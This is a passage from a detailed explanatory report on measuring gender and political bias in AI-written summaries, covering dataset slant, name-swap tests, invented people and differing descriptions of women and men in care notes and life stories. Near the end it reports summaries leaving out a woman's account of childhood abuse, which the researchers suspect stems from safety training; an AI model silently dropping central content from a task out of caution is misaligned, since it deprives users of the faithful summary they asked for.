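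In AllSides' 2023 reviews of CNN, a right-leaning reviewer objected to a run of stories that made Trump, his supporters and the police look bad, and another objected to the phrase "GOP radicals". A left-leaning reviewer saw a "valid attempt at balance" but agreed that CNN's choice of stories and words took it out of the centre. In the 2025 review of the Daily Mail, a left-leaning reviewer said that it mostly picked stories of interest to the right, while a right-leaning one called it sensationalist but not necessarily politically biased. AllSides' *BBC Media Bias Review Reveals Left-Wing Tilt* reports that the whole team saw some leftward bias at the BBC in 2020, mostly in its choice of stories.

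These examples illustrate how each outlet could slant a dataset, but they all date from after the datasets' articles were written and reflect the impressions of a few readers.

### Are the reference summaries more slanted than the articles?

A summary can be slanted even when the article is balanced. In its 2025 review, AllSides describes a Daily Mail report on the Trump administration's claim that the painkiller Tylenol is a risk factor for autism. The report set out the administration's views in detail and included sceptical doctors further down. A summary drawn from the top of that article would include the claim but omit the doctors' scepticism. XSum clearly carries this risk because its reference summaries are the articles' opening sentences.

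Summaries could also be less slanted than their articles. An editor who reduces an angry column to three bullet points may drop most of the loaded language, and a 23-word BBC introduction has little room for it. Only an audit could show which effect is stronger.

Such an audit would be fairly easy. Xia and colleagues scored articles and their AI-written summaries on the same five-point scale, and researchers could do the same with articles and their reference summaries. They would need to hide the outlet's name and check a sample by hand. They should also record which side's arguments each summary leaves out, since a summary can be neutral in tone and still report only one side.

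### Politics in web text

Summarisation models also learn from the much larger collections used in pretraining. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined datasets used to train OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, three openly documented models. They drew random samples of 500,000 documents from the largest dataset and 200,000 from most of the others, excluding code and mathematics, and then removed non-English text. Two language models labelled each remaining document as left, right or neutral. The neutral label included text with no political content.

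| Dataset | Used for | Documents | Left | Right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | pretraining OLMo 3 | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | later pretraining of OLMo 3 | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | pretraining Falcon2 | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | pretraining Pythia | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
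| SFT-Mix | fine-tuning OLMo 3 on example answers | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO-Mix | training OLMo 3 on preferred answers | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, although around 95% of the pretraining documents are neither. The gap could be wider than measured, because the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles in a hand-labelled news sample but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. But its test on web documents included no neutral ones, so nobody knows how often it mislabels neutral web pages as partisan. If it labelled 1% of neutral pages as left-leaning, those errors would account for about a quarter of Dolma 3's left-leaning share.

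Ceron and colleagues also checked the result using outlet labels. Of the documents they could match to a left- or right-leaning news outlet, 80% to 86% came from left-leaning ones. This adds little support for the result, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79%) counted as left-leaning.

The team then compared the data with the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and the environment. They asked each model to respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, and collected 2,160 answers to each statement by varying the wording and instructions. They scored the training data's position on a policy as (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents that supported it and O the number that opposed it. Across the eight issues, the correlation between a model's positions and those in its training data averaged 0.88. It ranged from 0.66 (not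 statistically significant) for Pythia to 0.96 for OLMo 3 after fine-tuning on example answers.

Ceron and colleagues stress that this does not show that the data caused the positions. Each correlation also rests on only eight points, so the uncertainty is large. For Falcon2, the estimate is 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.98. The pretraining datasets are so alike in their positions (their average correlation is 0.96) that Falcon2's answers would probably match Dolma 3 almost as well as its own training data. To find out whether the text itself shapes a model's positions, researchers have to train models on deliberately partisan material and compare them.

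A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the lean. If a model's position on every issue were half as strong as the position in its data, the correlation would still be 1. And a model's position on a policy doesn't necessarily affect how it summarises. A model that favours free childcare could still accurately summarise an article arguing against it.

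## How can a model's own bias be told apart from the article's?

A summary may name four men and no women because the model is biased towards men, or because the article mentioned few women. Male words make up 74% of the gendered words in XSum's articles, so even an unbiased model would write mostly about men. To isolate the model's bias, researchers have to compare its summaries with a standard, and the choice of standard can reverse the result.

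### Counting words in the summaries

The simplest measure is the word-list score that Percy Liang and his co-authors designed for *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. They count the male and female words in all of a model's summaries taken together, using the twenty pairs described earlier. Then they work out each sex's share of the total and measure how far the shares lie from a reference:

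score = ½ (|share_F − reference_F| + |share_M − reference_M|)

Statisticians call this the total variation distance. HELM sets the reference share for each sex at one half. Its worked example has five male words and two female ones, which gives ½ (|2/7 − 1/2| + |5/7 − 1/2|) = 0.214. With only two groups, the score is the gap between the male share and 50%. It is 0 for an even split and 0.5 when every gendered word belongs to one sex. It doesn't show which sex has more words, so five female words and two male ones would also score 0.214.

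A variant of the score uses only the texts that contain a particular word, to test whether a model links that word to one sex. If the texts containing "mathematician" have three male words and one female word, the score for that word is 0.25.

Both versions are crude. A model that wrote only about men in half its summaries and only about women in the other half could get a perfect overall score. HELM also warns that writers explicitly label some groups more often than others. "Female nurse" and "male nurse" can carry different assumptions, but each adds one word to the count. The word list also mistakenly has "femen" in place of "females", so it counts "males" but not "females".

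Steen and Markert's more serious objection is that the even split penalises a summariser for reflecting its articles faithfully. Copying the first three sentences of each XSum article scores 0.23 against an even split, although copying adds no bias. An even split is easier to defend when there is no source to misrepresent. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) uses one for invented stories, to give under-represented groups more visibility. For summaries, Steen and Markert keep the formula but replace the even split with the male and female shares in the articles, which HELM's definition allows.

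### Four artificial summarisers

To test both baselines, Steen and Markert built four simple summarisers whose biases they knew in advance:

- The random summariser picks three sentences at random.
- The lead summariser copies the first three sentences.
- The topic-driven summariser picks sentences at random, but takes six from a sport article, one from a family article and three from any other.
- The sexist summariser picks the three sentences with the most male words from a sport article, and the three with the most female words from a family article. It picks at random from the rest.

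A good measure should give the sexist summariser the worst score. Neither baseline does so.

| Dataset and baseline | Sexist | Topic-driven | Lead | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, equal baseline | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| CNN/DailyMail, adjusted baseline | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| XSum, equal baseline | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| XSum, adjusted baseline | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

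With the equal baseline, the sexist summariser appears to be the fairest of the four in both datasets, and almost perfectly fair in CNN/DailyMail. The adjusted baseline correctly rates the random and lead summarisers as unbiased, but still rates the topic-driven summariser as more biased than the sexist one.

A small example shows how the sexist summariser succeeds. Suppose a sport article contains nine male words and one female word, and a family article contains five of each. A summariser that keeps five male words from the first and five female words from the second produces an even split, so it scores 0 on the equal baseline, even though it has dropped the female word from the sport article and all the male words from the family article. The gendered words in the two articles are 70% male, so it scores 0.20 on the adjusted baseline. In CNN/DailyMail, women's share of the gendered words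 in sport articles was already so low that removing them had little effect on the overall balance, while the family articles had plenty of female words to keep. Together, the two scores imply that the sexist summaries were about 52% male, compared with 62% for the articles.

The topic-driven summariser has the opposite problem. It doesn't use gender, but it takes more text from sport, where most of the people are men, so its summaries are about 76% male.

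Steen and Markert regard the topic-driven summariser as unbiased because the link between subject and gender comes from the articles, but this is open to dispute. A news service that gave sport six times as much space as family stories would show its readers fewer women, whatever rule it followed. The law distinguishes between treating women differently, as the sexist summariser does, and affecting them differently, as the topic-driven one does. Someone who cares mainly about women's visibility might object to both, but they need different remedies, and the word-list score does not distinguish between them.

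Researchers could score each subject separately, or pick a balanced set of articles, but they would have to know beforehand which imbalances to look for. They could also ask a language model to write balanced articles, but those articles might carry the model's own biases. Steen and Markert altered real articles instead.

### The name-swap test

Their name-swap test starts with 683 articles from the Wall Street Journal and the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The articles come from OntoNotes, a collection whose annotations mark people's names and link mentions of the same person. A program that changes "David Marsh" to "Susan Marsh" needs these links to change every "he" that refers to him. Software can find the links, but it may make gender-biased mistakes of its own.

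A program identifies each person's first name and surname, assigns the person a sex, and changes the first name, pronouns and title to match. The new first names are popular ones from the 1990 US census. Surnames and all other words stay the same. In the port-strike article, the mediator might be Susan Marsh in one version and David Marsh in another.

Each article gets 20 versions, for a total of 13,660. Half the people in each version are women and half are men, so they compete for places in the summary. The versions come in pairs with the sexes reversed, so each person is a woman exactly as often as a man. The mediator is equally important to the story in every version, so an unbiased model should mention Susan as often as David. Steen and Markert also made a second set of the same size, in which everyone in a given version has the same sex, to compare the summaries of all-female and all-male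 versions.

The model then summarises every version, and another program matches the names in each summary to the people in the article. A match requires the right surname, and any other word in the name must be the assigned first name or a title. When Steen and Markert checked 140 articles and summaries by hand, only 2 of 208 matches were wrong. The program was less reliable at spotting hallucinated people, since 13 of the 40 names it flagged were supported by the article. Only two of those 13 had a gender label, so these errors could have little effect on the results.

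### Three scores from the swapped articles

Inclusion bias means that a person's group affects their chance of being mentioned when their prominence in the article is equal. To measure it, Steen and Markert convert each group's chance of inclusion, p, into odds, p/(1 − p). They divide the larger odds by the smaller and subtract 1:

inclusion bias = [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₂/(1 − p₂)] − 1

If a model mentions men with probability 0.5 and women with probability 0.4, the odds are 1 and 0.667. Their ratio is 1.5, so the score is 0.5, even though men are only 25% more likely to be mentioned. Steen and Markert use odds so that they can compare models that name many people with models that name few.

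The score doesn't show which group the model favours, and it can't fall below zero, so chance will usually push it slightly above. To judge whether a small score could be due to chance, Steen and Markert recalculate it many times on random resamples of the articles and report the range of results.

They also checked whether the test could detect a deliberate bias by instructing Llama-2 13B, a chat model, to focus on the women in each text. Its inclusion score rose from 0.04 to 0.71. At that score, if a man had a 30% chance of being mentioned, a woman would have about a 42% chance. The word-list score rose to 0.42, which implies that roughly nine in ten gendered words were now female. Inclusion bias measures only whether the summary names a person, so a passing mention counts as much as a central role, while the word-list score also reflects how much the summary says about each person. The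 check shows that the test can detect a blatant bias, but it doesn't establish the smallest bias the test can detect.

For hallucination bias, Steen and Markert look only at people the model has added. They again use the total variation distance to measure how far the split between men and women is from 50–50. If nine of ten added people are men, the score is 0.4. An even split is a reasonable baseline here because the article gives no reason to add anyone.

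This score doesn't measure how often a model invents people. A model that invented only one person, a man, in 10,000 summaries would get the maximum score of 0.5. Small numbers also inflate the score. If a model invented four people, each equally likely to be male or female, its score would average about 0.19. The score is therefore useful only alongside the number of hallucinations.

The program guesses an invented person's sex by counting the pronouns in the Wikipedia article with exactly the same name. If that fails, it uses census data on first names. Wikipedia covers men better than women, which could bias the result, but Steen and Markert found no sign of this when they inspected the failures.

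The third measure, distinguishability, tests whether summaries differ with the sex of the people in the article, in any way at all. It uses the all-female and all-male versions. Steen and Markert first replace names with markers and pronouns with "they", to remove the obvious clues. For each summary, they calculate its average similarity to the other summaries from same-sex versions of that article, and to those from opposite-sex versions. They do this once with word counts and once with a model that compares meanings. If the summary is closer to its own group, it counts as distinguishable:

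distinguishability = 2 × (share of summaries closer to their own group) − 1

A score of 0 means the method does no better than a coin toss, while 60% correct gives 0.2. The formula counts ties as failures, so a summariser that wrote identical text for every version would score −1. Frequent ties could also hide real differences in other summaries.

Steen and Markert treat distinguishability as an early warning, because a difference may be harmless. A high score is a reason to read the summaries and find out what has changed.

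### Do swapped articles give a fair test?

Changing names can make an article odd. The program leaves "chairman" alone, so it can produce "Chairman Diane Sasser". It also misses names inside other names, such as the "Bush" in "the Bush administration". In articles about historical events, the changed names may contradict what the model learned in training, and the model may put the real person's name back. The test then records a hallucination that the swap caused. When Steen and Markert repeated the test with surnames changed too, the hallucination score fell noticeably for only one of seven models.

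They also asked another language model, GPT-3.5, to rate from 1 to 5 how well the summaries captured the important content. For six of the seven models, the average rating for swapped articles was within about 0.13 points of the rating for the originals, so the swaps apparently did little damage in most cases. For the smallest chat model, the average fell from 3.85 to 3.50.

To deal with words like "chairman", the researchers corrected 100 articles by hand and ran the test again. They report no significant effect, which seems right for inclusion bias. But the distinguishability of Llama-2 70B's summaries, measured with word counts, rose from 0.10 to 0.26, and the uncertainty ranges do not overlap. There may be a trivial explanation, since the method hides names and pronouns but not "chairman" and "chairwoman", which could reveal a person's sex.

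Names also signal more than gender. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six models to fill blanks in sentences by choosing between pairs of first names, and collected 300,000 answers. Gender influenced the choices most, but a name's age, popularity and racial associations mattered too. If the women's names in a swap test sound older than the men's, a difference that looks like gender bias could partly be age bias.

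Researchers in other fields have separated these effects. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that prioritise emergency patients, changes a patient's stated gender while keeping the name, and separately swaps one name for another of the same gender and race. It excludes swaps that make no medical sense, such as a pregnant man. For summaries of résumés, *Bias in the Tails* (2026) tells models not to name the applicant. The summaries contained no gendered pronouns, and 99.6% omitted the first name, so any remaining differences had to lie in how the models described the person. This method can't be used to measure inclusion in news summaries, because who gets named is part of what is being measured.

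Swapping names in an article gives good evidence of how a model reacts to signs of a person's sex, but whatever names are chosen, it deliberately excludes bias that comes from summarising some topics better than others. If a model handled business stories well and family stories badly, women would be worse affected because they appear more often in family stories. The name-swap test would miss this, because a Wall Street Journal article about a male executive is still about an executive after a woman's name is inserted. HELM swaps group terms in some of its other tests, though not for summarisation, and warns that the method misses unfairness when the texts about two groups differ in more complex ways.

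In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) apply this test to eight newer models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, as one of twelve fairness tests. They reduce each test to a single score between 0 and 1, which makes models easy to compare but hides whether a poor result comes from leaving people out or from inventing them. They also give news summaries the lowest of three weights, arguing that readers can usually turn to other sources.

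### Swapping politicians

The same idea works for politics. Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, collected 157,648 news articles from 2020 and 2021 that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. They replaced each man's name with the other's, and also with Barack Obama's and George W. Bush's. Because Bush and Trump are both Republicans, party alone cannot explain any difference in how a model treats them.

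For each pair of summaries, Zhou and Tan counted how often the politician's name appeared in each summary, relative to its length. They then used a paired t-test to check whether the average difference within pairs was larger than chance would explain. They did the same for "Vice President" and "administration".

With so many articles, the t-test can detect differences too small to matter. For the Trump articles, an average difference of 0.5% of a standard deviation would be statistically significant. The paper uses arrows to show each result's direction and level of significance, but readers have to get the sizes from its published code. A row of arrows is therefore good evidence that a difference exists, but not that a reader would notice it.

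It is also less clear what an unbiased model should do. The gender of the mediator in the port strike doesn't affect the story, so the summaries should match. But a 2020 article about Trump's impeachment becomes false if Biden's name replaces Trump's, and a model that has learned about both men may reasonably summarise it differently. Zhou and Tan decline to say what the ideal summary would be, but they note that treating politicians differently may reflect a nuanced model, though this would not justify every difference. Their test detects a model's sensitivity to a name, but showing that a particular difference is unfair requires a separate argument.

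### Measuring left and right

Political slant can also affect summaries that combine several outlets' reports. Huang and colleagues use several measures of this slant, including ones based on equal shares, the mix of articles and how the summary describes particular people.

Their equality gap uses a classifier to label each summary sentence as left, centre or right, then subtracts the smallest share from the largest. If 15% of the sentences are left, 20% centre and 65% right, the gap is 0.50. The measure ignores the articles, so it has the same weakness as HELM's even split. Faithful summaries of mostly left-leaning articles would show a large gap. The gap can be zero only if the number of sentences in the summary is a multiple of three. The most even division of ten sentences is four, three and three, which leaves a gap of 0.10.

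The second measure compares the summary with the mix of leanings in the articles, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the least movement needed to turn one mix into the other, where moving from left to centre counts as one step and from left to right as two. If a third of the articles come from each leaning and the summary is again 15% left, 20% centre and 65% right, then 18.3 percentage points move two steps from left to right, and 13.3 move one step from centre to right. The distance is 2 × 0.183 + 0.133 = 0.50.

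In principle, this is the better way to separate the model's slant from the articles', but both sides of the comparison are doubtful. The articles' leanings come from outlet ratings, which have the problems described earlier. For the summary, Huang and colleagues run the classifier on the whole text and treat the probability it gives each label as that side's share of the content. But a 65% probability that a summary leans right does not mean that 65% of its content leans right. When the articles are an even mix, a summary gets a perfect score only if the classifier gives every label the same probability. If the classifier gave "centrist" a probability of 100%, the summary's distance from the even mix would be 0.67, worse than for the right-leaning summary above.

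The same classifier causes a different problem for the equality gap, because it learned from labels given to whole articles. A single sentence, such as "The Senate will vote on Tuesday", often contains no political clue, yet the classifier must label it left, centre or right. If it tends to favour one label for short, bland sentences, the summaries will look slanted. Researchers could estimate this error by running the classifier on single sentences from the original articles and comparing the results with the articles' labels.

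The third measure compares sentiment towards named people and organisations in the articles and the summary. Huang and colleagues take the two names that appear most often in both. A second classifier labels each mention as positive, neutral or negative, and the Wasserstein distance measures how much the two sets of labels differ. In one of their examples, 5% of the articles' mentions of Robert Mueller, who led the inquiry into Russian interference in the 2016 US election, were negative and the rest were neutral. In the summary 67% were negative, so the distance was 0.62. But the example shows only three summary sentences about Mueller, so changing one negative label would lower that percentage by about 33 points.

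The classifier may also confuse a person's own attitude with the writer's attitude towards that person. In another example, mentions of Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani go from 7% negative in the articles to 50% negative in the summary. One summary sentence given as evidence reports that he criticised a judge's decision. That sentence is negative about the decision but not obviously about Giuliani.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that measures based on proportions can miss slanted wording, and recommend that people also check some of the summaries. For example, a summary of a port strike could give the union and the employers two sentences each but use loaded verbs for only one of them.

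## Do models write about women and men differently when they summarise?

When a model summarises a news article, it is about as likely to name a woman as an equally prominent man. It is clearer that when models add people who are not in the article, most of those people are men, and that some models stress different things about women and men, including their health. Most of this evidence comes from models that are now old, small or both.

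### Who gets mentioned

Steen and Markert ran their name-swap test on seven models. Four were purpose-built summarisers from around 2020, made by fine-tuning BART and Pegasus separately on CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The other three were Llama-2 chat models from 2023, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each model summarised all 13,660 altered articles.

The inclusion scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.04, where 0 means no bias. Llama-2 13B scored 0.04, which means that if one sex had a 30% chance of being mentioned, the other would have about a 31% chance. Some estimates are less precise than others, but even at 0.11, the top of the widest uncertainty range (for BART-XSum), the second chance would be only 32%.

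Steen and Markert did find a difference when they ran the same test with names stereotypically associated with Black and white people. BART-XSum scored 0.17, favouring people with Black-associated names, while the other six models scored 0.04 or less. The low scores for gender are therefore unlikely to mean that the test detects only blatant bias.

However, these results may partly reflect how journalists write. News articles usually open with the most important facts, so a model can produce a decent summary by following the order of the text, without selecting people by importance. Steen and Markert warn that bias could be greater when it is harder to choose what to include, such as in summaries of several documents.

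Student feedback is one such case, because a set of comments has no opening paragraph to follow. In *A Fairness Analysis of Human and AI-Generated Student Reflection Summaries*, Baghel, Lekshmi Narayanan and Yoder used software to find topics that were more common in the reflections of female or male students in university science and engineering classes, then checked which of these topics the summaries covered. Abstractive AI summaries tended to cover the men's topics more, while human and extractive summaries showed no clear bias. This was not a swap test, so the difference may be due to something other than gender. For example, the men's topics may have been easier to put into general terms.

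### An earlier study that found more men

According to Steen and Markert, *How (Un)Fair is Text Summarization?* (2023), by Hannah Brown and Reza Shokri, found instead that summaries over-represented men. Brown and Shokri used documents generated by GPT-2, an early language model, and measured gender with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear with.

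Both results could be right. Suppose GPT-2 generates a hundred articles about port strikes, with equal numbers of women and men, but usually makes the union leader a man and the café owner a woman. A summariser that always keeps the union leader and drops the café owner will name mostly men, even if a person's sex has no effect on whether it keeps them. In the name-swap test, the union leader is a woman in half the versions, so the same summariser would score 0.

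Steen and Markert think that people invented by the models probably also explain part of the disagreement. If a model keeps 100 men and 100 women from its articles and invents nine men and one woman, 52% of the people in its summaries are men, even though it selected fairly. Word embeddings may widen the gap because they pick up the associations of ordinary words as well as names, so a summary that kept "league" and dropped "children" could look more male even if it left out no women.

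The name-swap test gives better evidence on the narrow question of whether a model leaves a woman out because she is a woman, since it keeps the story the same. But neither study measures what readers of ordinary news would see, because one used artificially balanced articles and the other used machine-written articles.

### Whom the models invent

All seven models invented far more men than women. The table leaves out invented people whose sex the program could not determine, such as a "Greene" with no first name, who appears 91 times in one BART model's summaries.

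| Model | Invented men | Invented women | Male share | Invented people per 1,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 238 | 29 | 89% | 20 |
| BART, XSum | 1,465 | 212 | 87% | 123 |
| Pegasus, CNN/DailyMail | 170 | 24 | 88% | 14 |
| Pegasus, XSum | 662 | 153 | 81% | 60 |
| Llama-2 7B | 290 | 32 | 90% | 24 |
| Llama-2 13B | 545 | 35 | 94% | 42 |
| Llama-2 70B | 259 | 26 | 91% | 21 |

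The hallucination score is the distance from an even 50% split, so BART's 89% on CNN/DailyMail gives a score of 0.39. The versions trained on XSum invented people four to six times as often as those trained on CNN/DailyMail. This is consistent with XSum's reference summaries, which often contain facts that the article lacks.

The counts exaggerate the amount of evidence, because a model can invent the same man in all 20 versions of an article. Steen and Markert allowed for this by resampling the original articles. The results still show that all seven models invent more men than women, but the exact size of the imbalance is unclear. For Pegasus trained on CNN/DailyMail, the range was 0.14 to 0.50, meaning that between 64% and 100% of its invented people would be men. For the other six models, the bottom of the range was at least 0.22, or 72% men.

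Many of the invented people are politicians from the time of the articles, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, Boris Yeltsin and the East German leader Erich Honecker. The model adds a first name to a bare surname, or restores the real name after the swap has changed it. Steen and Markert checked Llama-2's inventions by hand and found that most were of this kind. They think more of the invented people are men because men dominated the news of the period.

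Writing "Mikhail Gorbachev" for "Mr Gorbachev" would be correct in an unaltered article, so this habit is often harmless. But the models can pick the wrong person. BART-XSum wrote "George W. Bush" 315 times and "George H. W. Bush" 25 times, although in articles from Gorbachev's day "Bush" would usually have meant the father. In the same way, a summary could replace a little-known woman with a famous man who shares her surname.

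Summaries from BART and Pegasus also attributed articles to people who hadn't written them. The versions trained on CNN/DailyMail credited articles from the Wall Street Journal and Xinhua to CNN contributors such as Bob Greene, David Frum and Peter Bergen. Frida Ghitis is the only woman among either model's ten most frequent false attributions. BART-XSum named Farai Sevenzo, a BBC contributor, 352 times. Many summaries from the XSum models began by introducing a series of letters from African-American journalists, then named a columnist.

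The name swaps can hardly explain these false credits. The models presumably learned to add them from reference summaries that introduced a columnist. Sevenzo accounts for 24% of the men BART-XSum invented, but without him the male share would still be 84%.

### "First woman"

Summaries of all-female and all-male versions of an article also differed in wording, even after Steen and Markert hid names and pronouns. BART's distinguishability scores of 0.21 to 0.24 mean that a program could tell whether a summary came from the female or male version about 61% of the time. Llama-2's scores of 0.04 to 0.09 correspond to an accuracy of 52% to 55%, which is close to guessing.

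The differences did not seem to be in quality. In GPT-3.5's ratings, the largest gap between the sexes was 0.07 points out of five, in favour of the women's versions. Steen and Markert therefore read the summaries of the articles where the difference was greatest.

BART-XSum's summaries sometimes mentioned a woman's sex when reporting her appointment to a powerful post. For example, one described Melissa Levin as her company's first female executive, though the article did not say she was. The phrase "first woman" appeared 12 times and "first female" 11 times, while "first man" appeared once and "first male" never appeared. Besides being false, such phrases present a woman in charge as an exception.

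Half of the 13,660 versions in this part of the test were all-female, so the phrases appeared in roughly one in 300 of their summaries. Several may come from the same few articles. BBC journalists often mention that a woman is the first to hold a post, because that is part of the news, and the model may have learned to reproduce this. But Pegasus, trained on the same BBC summaries, did not show the pattern, so the dataset can't be the whole explanation.

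### Court judgments

*Questioning Biases in Case Judgment Summaries* (Deroy and Maity, 2023) found a slight lean towards women in legal summaries. Deroy and Maity counted male and female words in UK and Indian supreme court judgments and in summaries of them. They tested two OpenAI GPT-3.5 models, including the one then used in ChatGPT, and several summarisers fine-tuned on legal documents.

In the UK judgments and in experts' summaries of them, 36% of the gendered words were female. In ChatGPT's summaries, the female share was 40% or 41%, depending on the prompt. The share also rose for the Indian judgments, from 36% to 40%. The legal models' summaries also had a higher female share than the judgments.

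However, the word counts look wrong. Deroy and Maity had 100 UK judgments for testing and report 148,233 gendered words in the originals. That is nearly 1,500 per judgment, or one word in ten if a judgment runs to 15,000 words. Unless the counts cover more than the test judgments, the program may have matched letters inside longer words, such as the "he" in "the" and the "her" in "whether". A model that used "the" less often than a judge would then seem to favour women. Deroy and Maity also ran no swap test, so even accurate counts might only reflect which parts of a judgment each model kept.

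### Whose needs the summary stresses

Better evidence comes from social care, where a summary can influence how much help someone gets. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used social workers' descriptions of older people's needs from the records of a London local authority. Rickman had Meta's Llama 3 tidy each note and then rewrite it with the person's sex swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith".

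Rickman left out notes that would not describe a comparable situation after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence. Both versions also had to have the same number of sentences, and matching sentences had to have the same number of words, not counting words such as "man" and "woman". That left 617 pairs. Four models summarised every note at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were BART (the CNN/DailyMail version), Google's T5, and two 2024 models, Google's Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B.

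Gemma's summaries differed most.

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women's versions | Men's versions |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

Summaries about men contained 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms than those about women. These gaps are modest, but the choice of words often made a man's needs sound more serious. One man's summary said he had gone into hospital after a fall and received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's version mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Another summary described a man as having a "complex medical history", while the woman's version described a 78-year-old lady living alone in a town house. Gemma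 also described women more often as coping "despite" their limitations.

The word "text" appears more in summaries about women because Gemma often opened them by saying that the text describes the woman's care needs, but opened summaries about men by stating the man's needs. In a summary limited to 50 tokens, mentioning the text uses space that could have gone to a diagnosis.

Gemma's summaries of women were also slightly more positive in tone than those of men, according to two programs that score sentiment. This could put women at a disadvantage, because care goes to the people who seem to need it most.

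The gap arose mostly because Gemma left out details of women's health that it kept for men, not because it invented illnesses. Rickman searched all four models' summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a term did not appear in the original notes, 11 of them about women.

BART's and T5's summaries of women and men differed less often, but some of the differences were striking. In one pair, BART added that a woman "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs" and left this out for the man. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, which could be chance, but Rickman points out that even one such sentence might change what a social worker does. T5 wrote that one man "is fine", but described the woman in the female version of the same note as dishevelled and wearing dirty clothes. The BART model trained on CNN/DailyMail had named women and men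 almost equally in Steen and Markert's test, so a model with a good inclusion score may still describe them differently.

Llama 3 showed no significant differences on any measure. It had the advantage of summarising notes it had written itself, and a model may handle text in its own style more consistently. That can't explain Gemma's results, because Gemma received the same matched pairs.

The statistical evidence is stronger for single words than for the health themes. The test for themes treats every word as separate evidence, but six summaries of one note are bound to repeat one another, so the test probably overstates how certain the 5% and 8% gaps are. For single words, Rickman also required a difference to appear in a second analysis that accounted for which note each summary came from. About 400 artificial notes gave similar results for both Gemma and Llama 3. The study did not test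 whether social workers who read these summaries would give women less care.

### Whose life story changes

Models can also treat men less favourably than women when they summarise. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had three small open models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) summarise 154 interviews in which Americans described the main chapters of their lives. The researchers wanted to know whether psychologists could safely use such summaries to find themes across many interviews.

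One study used word lists for emotions and other traits to measure how far each summary moved away from the speaker's own account, and compared the shifts for Black and white women and men. The summaries tended to make white men's stories more positive. The two Llama models gave Black men's stories more words suggesting strength and control. The interviews differ, though, so some of these shifts may depend on what people talked about.

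In a second experiment, Subbiah and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt stating the speaker's race and gender, and checked which themes became more or less common. With Llama 3.1 8B, "hard work" appeared more often for speakers labelled as white men and less often for those labelled as white women. With all three models, growth or self-awareness appeared less often for those labelled as Black men. Since the interview stayed the same, the label is the likely cause. But the researchers compared many themes, groups and models, so a few of their significant results are probably due to chance, and they describe many of the shifts as small.

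Three psychology researchers also read eight of the interviews in full and judged the summaries. On average, they saw gender stereotypes in 25% to 33% of the summaries of men, depending on the model, and in 8% to 12% of those of women. For all three models, they rated the summaries of men as less accurate. One man had described doing well at school before family troubles led him into addiction, but the summary left out his early success and presented his whole life as revolving around addiction.

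The models also summarised women's stories poorly. One woman spoke at length about being molested as a child, which may have been the most important event in her account, but the summaries did not mention it. Subbiah and colleagues suspect that safety training may have taught the models to avoid the subject.

The smallest model produced the fewest gender stereotypes, and Subbiah and colleagues suggest that more capable models may learn subtler biases. The evidence for this is thin. The experts saw stereotypes in 17% of the 3B model's summaries and 21% of the 8B model's, but with only eight interviews, that gap is about a third of one interview. Models of 7 or 8 billion parameters are also small by current standards. The result is a reason not to assume that bigger models are fairer, but it doesn't show that they are worse.

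### Newer models

Mekky and colleagues repeated the name-swap test on eight models released in 2024 and the first half of 2025.

| Model | Word-list score | Inclusion score | Hallucination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.012 | 0.048 | 0.500 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.126 | 0.056 | 0.375 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.450 |
| o4-mini | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.314 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.289 |
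| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.421 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.259 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.379 |

Selection is still nearly even between women and men. The highest inclusion score, for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, would turn a 30% chance of being mentioned into about 32%. GPT-4.1's word-list score is more surprising, because the balance of male and female words in its summaries differed by about 13 percentage points from the balance in the articles, while none of the seven older models differed by more than 7. The score doesn't show whether the share of male or female words rose, and the results table gives no uncertainty ranges.

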